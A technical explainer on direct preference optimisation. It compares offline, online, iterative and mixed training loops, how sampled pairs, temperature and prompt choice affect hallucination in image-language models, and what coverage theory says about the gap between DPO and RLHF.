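# Online and offline direct preference optimisation: how sampled responses and prompt choice change the result

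## Preference training, DPO and the tests used to judge it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response in each pair is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers soon adopted it. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or one of its variants.

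Offline DPO, the original form, uses a fixed set of response pairs that exists before training starts. In online DPO, the model being trained generates the responses during training, and an annotator (a person, a reward model or another language model) picks the better response in each pair. Online training costs more because of this generating and judging.

### From demonstrations to preference pairs

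A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a distribution over responses.

Pretraining on large amounts of text gives a model broad knowledge but little control over how it answers. Developers usually follow it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they gather prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable, token by token. Somebody has to supply the responses for the model to imitate, and Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert one. Developers also don't always want faithful imitation.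 In one of Rafailov and colleagues' examples, a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Comparisons can also be cheap. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, collected 10,000 human preferences on conversations about images for $3,000.

RLHF uses such comparisons in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which gives higher scores to the responses people preferred. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning towards this goal:

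$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge.

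The penalty is needed because the reward model is an approximation that is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from. If the policy moves too far, the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use KL divergence to measure how far training has moved the policy. In their experiments, quality first rose and then fell as the divergence grew, for both online and offline methods. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy's responses varied, whereas training for reward alone could collapse them into a single high-scoring answer.

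### How DPO turns the goal into a loss on pairs

DPO pursues the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation has three steps.

Suppose first that the reward is known. The KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, so the whole goal becomes one average, of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Some rearranging, which Lambert writes out line by line, shows that maximising this average is the same as minimising the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

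$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each scaled according to the reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so estimating it takes a great deal of computation.

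The second step solves this equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The third step brings in the annotator's choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, puts the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

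$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $D$ is the source of the pairs, and $\theta$ is the weights being trained. The log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$ measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does. Multiplied by $\beta$, it acts as an implicit reward.

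At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma$ gives 0.5, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one raises the modelled chance that the annotator prefers the chosen response to only 0.53. Raising it to 0.9 requires the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to increase about 3.5-billion-fold. Because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, small changes to each token can produce this increase. If each response has 200 tokens, it is enough for every token's probability to rise by between five and six per cent in the chosen response and fall by between five and six per cent in the rejected one.

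Each training step raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the rejected response higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

However, the loss depends only on the margin, so, as Lambert points out, both responses can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. The lost probability may go to responses that appear in no pair. He cautiously suggests this as one reason online methods can do better than plain DPO.

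The formula does not specify where the pairs in $D$ come from. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model generates both responses and people label them. They add that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets. When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, so that it more closely resembles the model that generated the data.

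### Who wrote the responses, and when did someone judge them?

Preference pairs differ in where the responses came from and when the feedback was given, and these two distinctions are often confused. Responses are on-policy if the current policy generated them, and off-policy if they come from another model, a person or an older version of the policy. Feedback is offline if it was all collected before training, and online if the annotator gives it during training.

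| | Judged before training | Judged during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Off-policy responses** | Offline DPO in its usual form | Possible but rare: fresh judgements on older responses |
| **On-policy responses** | True only at the first step, if the starting model wrote the pairs | Online DPO |

The lower left cell is easy to get wrong. A developer may sample responses from the model about to be trained, have them ranked, and then run DPO. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, still call this off-policy, because the policy changes with the first update while the responses stay the same. The mismatch is usually bigger when another model wrote the responses. In their test, GPT-2 Large assigned far lower probability to summaries from PaLM 2-S than to its own.

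Separating the authorship of responses from their timing allows a clean experiment. Tang and colleagues kept the loss, prompts and hyperparameters the same in both arms and changed only the source of the responses. They used IPO, a method closely related to DPO that has a squared loss.

The word "online" has no agreed definition, as Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They call training online if feedback arrives in real time, but mention researchers who would call even RLHF offline if its reward model never changes. That objection has some force, since a frozen reward model only extends old human judgements to new text. *RLHF Workflow* nonetheless uses "online iterative RLHF" for a recipe in which a preference model built from open datasets replaces human feedback.

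Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, treat the difference between offline and on-policy training as a matter of degree, measured by how many times a run of $T$ steps receives new preference pairs. Training is offline if this happens once, online if it happens more than once, and on-policy if it happens $T$ times. Iterative DPO, which samples new pairs from the latest model between rounds, falls in the middle. Its responses are on-policy at the start of a round and become less so as the round continues, yet Guo and colleagues class it as on-policy without qualification. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, use "online" as shorthand for both online and on-policy. Lambert reports that developers have used "on-policy" even more loosely, for a dataset in which only some of the responses came from the model they were tuning.

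*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a more recent survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), treats the two distinctions separately. It uses "on-policy" and "off-policy" to describe where the text comes from, and "online" and "offline" to describe whether fresh interaction continues.

Two papers that both report "online DPO" can differ in the reference model they use as well as in how they sample responses. In the formal definition in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), round $t$ samples responses from the current policy $\pi_t$, but every update uses the original $\pi_0$ as the reference. Xu and colleagues instead use the model that generated the latest responses as the reference.

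### How an image-language model reads a prompt

An image-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. It usually consists of a vision encoder, a language model and a network that connects them (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). In LLaVA, the open model family used in much of this research, the encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, and a learned projection maps these into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then processes image and text as one sequence. The DPO loss stays the same, and the prompt $x$ becomes a text instruction with an image.

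Such models hallucinate, meaning that they state things the image or the facts do not support. In an example from Sun and colleagues, LLaVA was shown a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and asked the rider's gender. It answered that the rider was a woman.

Part of the cause is the order of training. The language model learns from text alone before it receives any images. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* that the model therefore tends to favour memorised patterns and the wording of the prompt over the picture. The errors Li and colleagues counted fit this account. They tested four models on COCO, a photo collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. About half of the objects that the models invented were among the ten most frequent kinds in the collection. In photos of dining tables, more than half of the invented objects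 were among the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables.

Fine-tuning can make hallucination worse. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's 150,000 training conversations from captions and object positions, without seeing the images. Sun and colleagues found that some of these conversations do not match the images, and imitating those trains a model to hallucinate.

### What the tests measure

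POPE, from Li and colleagues, tests for hallucination with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the correct answers are yes. The other half ask about absent objects, which are chosen in three settings: at random, from the most frequent objects, or from those that often appear with what is in the picture. The last two settings target the habits just described. The full set has 27,000 questions over three image collections, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). Guessing scores 50%, and some early models did little better. In one setting, mPLUG-Owl answered yes 96% of the time and scored 53%. POPE's answer key contains errors, but researchers still use the test, for instance in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

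Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench because a model can answer such questions well and still invent objects when it describes a scene. The benchmark has 96 open-ended questions of eight types about images. GPT-4 grades the responses without seeing the image, using a reference answer and a short list of objects in the picture. Amirloo and colleagues found that this penalises correct detail, because anything true but missing from the reference can count as a hallucination. Their version, MMHALBench-V, keeps the questions but shows the image to the judge, GPT-4o. It agreed better with their human checks. Higher scores are better on both versions.

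Object recall measures how complete a caption is. The model writes a full caption for a COCO image, and the score is the share of the image's labelled objects that the caption mentions.

Other tests check general ability. LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild requires free-form answers, which a language model grades. On the related LLaVA-Bench, Sun and colleagues report scores relative to a text-only GPT-4's, so a result can exceed 100. TextVQA has questions about text in images, and GQA has questions about objects and how they relate. Both require short answers. MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning. Preference training seldom aims to improve these abilities, so Amirloo and colleagues use MM-Vet mainly to check that training hasn't weakened them.

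AlpacaEval is a common automatic test of instruction-following for text models. A language model compares each response with one from a baseline model, and the result is a win rate. Language-model judges have biases, and Lambert notes that GPT-4 is known to favour longer answers.

### Why a terse model can hallucinate less and help less

Each additional claim in a response adds a chance of error. If each object a model names in a caption has an independent 5% chance of being absent from the image, a caption with two objects contains an error about 10% of the time and a caption with ten objects about 40% of the time, even though the error rate per object is the same.

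In Li and colleagues' data, longer captions generally mentioned absent objects more often. When asked for a short caption, LLaVA wrote 64 words on average, and 33% of its captions mentioned an absent object. A differently worded request raised the average to 91 words and the share to 63%. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words with either wording and stayed below 4%. Length does not fully explain the differences, because MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest captions, at 116 words, but 32% of them mentioned an absent object, about half of LLaVA's 63%.

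Preference training can change a model's behaviour in either direction, depending on what the annotator rewards. Sun and colleagues found that RLHF made responses longer and that longer responses tended to contain more hallucinations, so they added a length penalty.

Amirloo and colleagues' results for LLaVA 1.6-7B, an older seven-billion-parameter model, probably show the opposite case. They trained it on RLHF-V, a dataset of model responses whose mistakes people had corrected. Its score on the image-judged MMHal-Bench rose from 2.75 to 3.26, but its LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild score fell from 80.9 to 70.6 and its object recall from 68.1% to 64.3%. Its POPE score also fell, from 86.4% to 83.9%, and POPE needs only one-word answers, so brevity gives no advantage there. The model seems more likely to have learned to say less than to interpret images more accurately.

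## How the offline, online and mixed training loops work

Offline, online, iterative and mixed DPO all minimise the same loss. They differ in how each training step gets its preference pairs, and therefore in how much randomness enters training and when.

### The offline loop

An offline run starts from a stored set of preference pairs. Each training step has four parts:

1. The training program loads a batch of pairs, often a few dozen.
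2. It computes the log-ratio $h_\theta$ of every response from the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities.
3. It computes the DPO loss on each pair and averages over the batch.
4. It changes the policy's weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss.

The program then loads the next batch. One pass through the whole set is an epoch, and developers often train for several. Amirloo and colleagues tried three, five and seven. The prompts, responses, labels and reference model stay fixed throughout, and the main random element is the order of the pairs. During training, the policy only assigns probabilities to existing responses and doesn't generate new ones, so developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and store them.

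Chance also affects the dataset, before training begins. verl-omni's *DPO Training*, a 2026 guide to a training library, includes an offline recipe for an image generator. A frozen model samples several candidate images for each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program saves a better and a worse one as a pair. Sampling again would have given different pairs. Every later run on the saved file uses the same pairs, so repeating the training with new seeds cannot show how much the result depends on which images were sampled.

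### One update in numbers

Take one pair partway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$. The log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 relative to the reference model, and that of the rejected response by 1. The policy is therefore about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen response, and 2.7 times as likely to give the rejected one. The margin is

$$m = \beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,] = 0.1 \times (2 - 1) = 0.1.$$

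Since $\sigma(0.1)$ is about 0.525, the loss is $-\log 0.525$, or about 0.644. It was 0.693 at the start of training. The gradient of the loss on this pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight, here about 0.475. The update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, although both are already more probable than they were under the reference model. If the step moves the log-ratios to 2.1 for the chosen response and 0.8 for the rejected one, the margin becomes 0.13, the loss 0.630 and the weight 0.468.

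Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight declines slowly, dropping below 0.05 only when the gap between the log-ratios reaches about 30. A larger $\beta$ makes it decline sooner. With $\beta = 0.5$, the original pair would have a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.378, so the policy would have less incentive to move further from the reference model. Amirloo and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.5.

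### The online loop

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, give an algorithm for online DPO that amounts to the following:

1. Draw a batch of prompts at random from the prompt set.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Choose one or more pairs from those responses.
4. Ask the annotator which response in each pair is better.
5. Update the policy with the DPO loss on the labelled pairs.
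6. Return to the first step with the changed policy.

The prompt set and the annotator stay fixed, and so does the reference model in this version. The loop draws prompts at random, and the policy samples each token of a response according to the probabilities it assigns. The choice of pairs can also be random, since eight responses make 28 possible pairs and the annotator may label only one. A reward model normally gives a response the same score every time, but a person, or a language model that samples its verdict, may judge the same pair differently a second time.

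Guo and colleagues introduced a loop of this kind in 2024, called online AI feedback. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and a second language model was instructed to pick the better one. Using a model as the annotator made the loop practical, because people could hardly judge new pairs between updates for thousands of steps. The model annotator also let Guo and colleagues change what training rewarded by rewording its instructions, whereas offline DPO would require labelling the dataset again.

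Amirloo and colleagues used the same approach for an image-language model, with the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6 as annotator for the 7-billion-parameter version. They found no noticeable bias in the annotator towards the response shown first or second. Also showing the annotator a correct answer made no significant difference to the trained model.

Each online update treats the sampled responses as fixed, so the gradient does not account for how new weights will change the responses. That effect appears only at the next step, when the updated policy generates the next batch.

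### The iterative loop

Sampling after every update is slow, so many developers sample in rounds. In a recipe from *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), the previous round's policy generates eight responses to every prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt form a pair, and the policy trains on these pairs before the next round begins. Each round is therefore an offline loop, with fixed pairs in random order.

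*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes these loops with one parameter, $s$. One copy of the model generates responses while another is trained, and the generator receives the trained weights after every $s$ updates. Online DPO has $s = 1$ and offline DPO has $s = \infty$. The paper also tests $s = 5$, 10 and 100. At $s = 100$, the last update before the generator receives new weights uses responses from a policy that is 99 updates old.

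Developers also have to decide whether to update the reference model between rounds. Liu and colleagues sample new responses every 32 steps, the interval that worked best in their instruction-following experiments, and then load both the policy and the reference model from the latest checkpoint. This resets every log-ratio to zero and the loss on every pair to 0.693. The penalty for drift then depends on distance from the last checkpoint, so the policy can move much further from its original state over many rounds. When Lanchantin and colleagues instead kept the original reference model during online training on maths problems, the policy's responses became much shorter and its validation reward fell.

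Some iterative runs also change the prompts between rounds. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes a three-round run of Direct Nash Optimization, a related method, that uses a different third of the prompts in each round. A difference between two rounds of such a run may come from the new prompts as much as the new policy.

### The mixed loop

Mixed DPO draws each pair at random from the fixed dataset or from the current policy. Amirloo and colleagues write its loss as

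$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x, \tilde y_w, \tilde y_l)\,\big], \qquad \alpha \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p).$$

The variable $\alpha$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If $\alpha = 1$, the training step uses the pair $(y_w, y_l)$ from the dataset. If $\alpha = 0$, the policy writes new responses to the same prompt, and the annotator ranks them to give the pair $(\tilde y_w, \tilde y_l)$. Setting $p = 1$ gives offline DPO, and $p = 0$ gives online DPO.

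Amirloo and colleagues used $p = 0.5$, so a batch of 32 prompts has 16 stored pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The expected loss is the same as if every prompt contributed both pairs, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. The coin flip adds some noise but avoids about half of the sampling and judging. Amirloo and colleagues compare the method to reinforcement learning with a replay buffer that holds both expert demonstrations and the model's own attempts. They recommend the method where offline and online training improve different abilities.

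*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) instead draws responses with equal probability from a fixed dataset and from the initial SFT model. Li and Khashabi call the SFT model's responses on-policy, but that model does not change, so the method mixes responses from two sources without needing feedback during training.

The two comparison methods, HyPO and DPO-Mix-P, are more complicated. HyPO applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and uses fresh samples only to estimate the KL penalty, so the fresh samples don't need an annotator. DPO-Mix-P draws responses from two blends of the current policy and the SFT model. One blend exaggerates the difference between the policy and the SFT model, which makes the responses that training has favoured even more likely.

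### Where chance enters

Some of the mixed-DPO scores in Amirloo and colleagues' experiments fell slightly outside the range between the offline and online scores. The researchers attribute this to the randomness of online sampling, but sampling is only one of several sources of randomness, and some of the others also affect offline training.

| Source of chance | Offline | Iterative | Online | Mixed |
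| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of the prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting values of any newly added weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rounding differences between runs on parallel hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wording of the responses | Before training only | Each round | Each step | When the coin flip calls for new responses |
| Annotator's verdicts | Before training only | Each round | Each step | When the coin flip calls for new responses |
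| Choice between stored and new pairs | No | No | No | Yes |

The second row applies to runs that use LoRA, a common way to save memory. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, some of which start at random values. Amirloo et al. and Oh et al. both used LoRA.

In an offline run, changing the seed mostly changes the order of the training pairs, and after a full epoch every run has trained on every pair. In an online run, a single different token can change a response. This changes the update, and the updated policy then generates different responses to later prompts. verl-omni warns users that reward curves may differ between online runs and that its example scripts do not fix the seed for the data. Even with a fixed seed, two runs may not be identical, because a tiny rounding difference can change which token the policy generates. Repeated runs are needed to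 measure how much final scores differ in practice.

### How many sampled pairs can teach the model about hallucination?

Suppose an image-language model hallucinates on a certain prompt with probability $q$. If the policy writes two independent responses, exactly one contains a hallucination with probability $2q(1-q)$. Such a pair is useful in the narrow sense that an annotator that notices the hallucination can teach the policy to avoid it. With eight independent responses, the probability of getting at least one with a hallucination and at least one without is $1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$.

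| Chance of hallucination, $q$ | Two responses | Eight responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

If the model nearly always hallucinates on a prompt, it rarely writes an accurate response for the annotator to choose, so the prompt is as unproductive as one on which the model hardly ever hallucinates.

If we sample two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, all with $q = 0.1$, the expected number of useful pairs is $5{,}000 \times 0.18 = 900$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{5{,}000 \times 0.18 \times 0.82}$, or about 27, so the count varies little by chance, and about 95% of runs would have between 850 and 950 useful pairs.

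The sampling seed has a large effect on which errors appear. If two runs sampled from the same policy with different seeds, a given prompt would yield a useful pair in both with probability $0.18^2$, or about 3%. Each run would have roughly 900 useful prompts, but they would share only about 162. Even on those, one run might sample a response that mentions a chair that isn't there, and the other a response that gets a colour wrong.

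The choice of prompts can change the number of useful pairs far more than the seed does. If all 5,000 prompts had $q = 0.5$, about 2,500 pairs would be useful. The number also depends on how $q$ varies across prompts, not just on its average. If the model hallucinates half the time on 1,000 of the prompts and never on the other 4,000, the average is still 0.1, but only about 500 pairs are useful. If it always hallucinates on 500 prompts and never on the rest, the average is again 0.1, but no pairs are useful.

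The other 4,100 pairs in the original example still affect training. In about 4,050 of them neither response hallucinates, and in about 50 both do. The annotator must choose on other grounds, such as detail, tone or length, and the policy learns those preferences too. Developers can leave such pairs out if only correctness matters. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped maths problems on which the sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, which removed roughly half of the problems in each batch.

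Annotators also make mistakes. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA picked the labelled winner in 94% of held-out pairs from the RLHF-V dataset. At that accuracy, about 55 of the 900 useful pairs would be mislabelled. The number could well be higher, because two responses from the same policy may be harder to tell apart than an original response and its human correction.

The share of useful pairs changes as the policy changes. If training lowers $q$ from 0.1 to 0.05, that share falls from 18% to 9.5%. An offline dataset contains the same errors for the whole run, whether or not the policy still makes them. Online sampling captures the errors the policy currently makes, but yields fewer of them as the policy improves.

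Sampling is also a poor way to find good responses that the policy rarely gives. If the best kind of response has a probability of 0.001, eight samples will include it less than 1% of the time. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the ordinary loop "passive online DPO" because it learns only from responses the current policy already tends to give.

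### Temperature, number of samples and pairing

Developers can change the odds in this calculation by adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. The program divides the policy's score for each possible token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, lower values make the most likely tokens even more likely, and higher values bring the probabilities closer together.

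Suppose that a hallucination depends on one token, and that at a temperature of 1 the policy gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. Sampling two responses to each of 5,000 prompts then yields about 900 useful pairs, in which one response is correct and the other is wrong. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong token's probability falls to 0.012 and the number of useful pairs to about 120. At a temperature of 2, the probability rises to 0.25 and the number of useful pairs to 1,875. However, a high temperature affects every token, so the responses also contain many errors that the policy would seldom make in normal use.

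*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in iterative DPO. Below a certain temperature, which differed between models, repeated samples were nearly identical and could not form pairs. Above it, lower temperatures worked better because the rejected responses were closer in quality to the chosen ones. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0. Li and Khashabi used 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, so their samples did not exactly follow the model's distribution.

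Taking more samples per prompt raises the chance of finding both good and bad responses. The usual method is to pair the best with the worst. If the annotator scores mainly for accuracy, this pairs an accurate response with an inaccurate one whenever the samples include both. If it scores mainly for length, the pair may be a long response and a short one that contain the same hallucination.

Sampling more responses per prompt does not always help. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number from 5 to 200 and trained on best-against-worst pairs, but AlpacaEval scores fluctuated or fell. They then chose seven points in each prompt's reward distribution, including the extremes and the mean, and trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean instead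 of the very worst. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with a response two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three percentage points better than the conventional method. When both responses were above the mean, one by two standard deviations and the other by one, the win rate was only 34.6%.

Training on the extreme pairs produced the lowest loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of 200 responses lies about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean on average. Such a response may be bad in an obvious way that the policy would rarely repeat, so training against it teaches the policy little.

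Their practical recipe uses the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five randomly picked samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as an approximation of the point two standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal distribution, it would be only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average, so the recipe's success suggests that the exact position matters less than avoiding the worst of all the samples.

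*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also treats the chosen response as more important than the rejected one. It cites earlier experiments in which rejecting a random response worked about as well as rejecting the worst, and argues that extra samples help mainly by supplying a better response to choose. Lanchantin and colleagues used every sample on maths problems by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one, and found no substantial change.

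### What sampling and judging cost

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* describes a three-round training run. In each round, generating five responses per prompt took three to four hours on four A100 GPUs, rating them with GPT-4o took about two hours with parallel requests or five to six without, and training took six to eight hours. Even with parallel requests, generating and rating responses took over 40% of the time. The whole run used about 64,000 prompts and roughly 128,000 GPT-4o calls, half to write an additional response for each prompt and half to rate the responses.

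*Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system, reports that generation typically takes over 70% of training time in reinforcement learning for language models generally. verl-omni lists 408 seconds per step for an online example and 14 for an offline one, both on four H800 GPUs. That ratio is weak evidence of how much time online sampling itself adds, because the online example trains an image generator and the offline one trains a model that answers questions about images, video and audio. The number of samples is more informative. Each online step generates 512 images, 16 for each of 32 prompts, and trains on 64 of them.

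Oh and colleagues tested whether selecting prompts and pairs gets more from each judgement than choosing them at random. The method they tested picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. It gave no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random choice.

Sampling less often saves more time because the generator can answer more prompts in parallel. With $s = 100$, it can answer the prompts for the next 100 updates without waiting for the policy to change. Asynchronous systems run generation and training at the same time on separate hardware. In both cases, the policy trains on responses from an older version of itself, and *Part II* warns that this can reduce accuracy.

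## What mathematical analysis says about where responses should come from

Online sampling can take up much of a training run, so developers need a reason to expect it to produce a better model. Several papers give mathematical reasons, but each analyses a simplified version of training, which limits what the results imply for real language models.

### Three possible answers, one missing from the data

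Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, so preference pairs sampled from it contain only A and B. If annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A 80% of the time, B 20% of the time and never gives C.

A policy that gives A 8% of the time, B 2% and C 90% has the same DPO loss. The loss depends only on how the ratio of A's probability to B's has changed, and that ratio is four to one in both policies. C could be gibberish, and training on this data would not penalise it.

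Coverage is how well the training responses represent those a good policy would give. DPO needs more than that, because its pairs must also represent what a bad policy would give. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this under an assumption that favours DPO. They assume that, on responses like those in the data, the implicit reward matches the true reward itself, not just differences in reward, up to a small average error. Even a small error can move probability to other responses. If the implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both A and B, and $\beta = 0.1$, the two answers together lose $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 10%, of the probability, and C gains it. The reference model never gives C, so the policy's KL divergence from it is infinite.

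RLHF measures its KL penalty on responses that the current policy writes. Once the policy starts to give C, the penalty appears, and no finite reward can outweigh it. Song and colleagues express the difference as two conditions on the same ratio:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C.$$

DPO needs the bound to hold for every possible policy (global coverage), while RLHF needs it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model (local coverage). The policy's shortfall from the best achievable score is then at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward. The local $C$ is never larger than the global one. The RLHF result also requires the reward model's scores to stay within some limit $R'$, which keeps the policy's KL divergence below $2R'/\beta$.

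Real language models give every response some probability, so the ratio is never infinite, but it can be enormous. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of one half, the response has a probability of $2^{-200}$, and the global $C$ must be at least $10^{60}$. A guarantee with a constant that large still holds, but it is too loose to be useful. The RLHF guarantee can be loose too. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20, which still lets the policy make a single response about 500 million times more likely. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect RLHF to be safer, but not an estimate of how much safer.

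These results also don't cover online DPO directly. Song and colleagues' online method is RLHF with a frozen reward model, and they leave methods that collect new preference labels during training to future work. But online DPO has a similar safeguard, because if the policy starts to produce C, C appears in the new pairs and the annotator can reject it.

Song and colleagues tested their diagnosis with HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to offline DPO. On TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model three times with each method. HyPO raised the average win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse than RLHF, so the missing penalty seems to explain only part of the gap.

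### When similar responses fill the gaps

Two other papers, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), reach a different conclusion about missing responses. Their theorems state that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it never appears in the data, so a good answer missing from the dataset would stay as rare as before. This can hold only approximately, because probabilities must sum to one. If the responses in the data lose probability overall, the missing ones must gain it.

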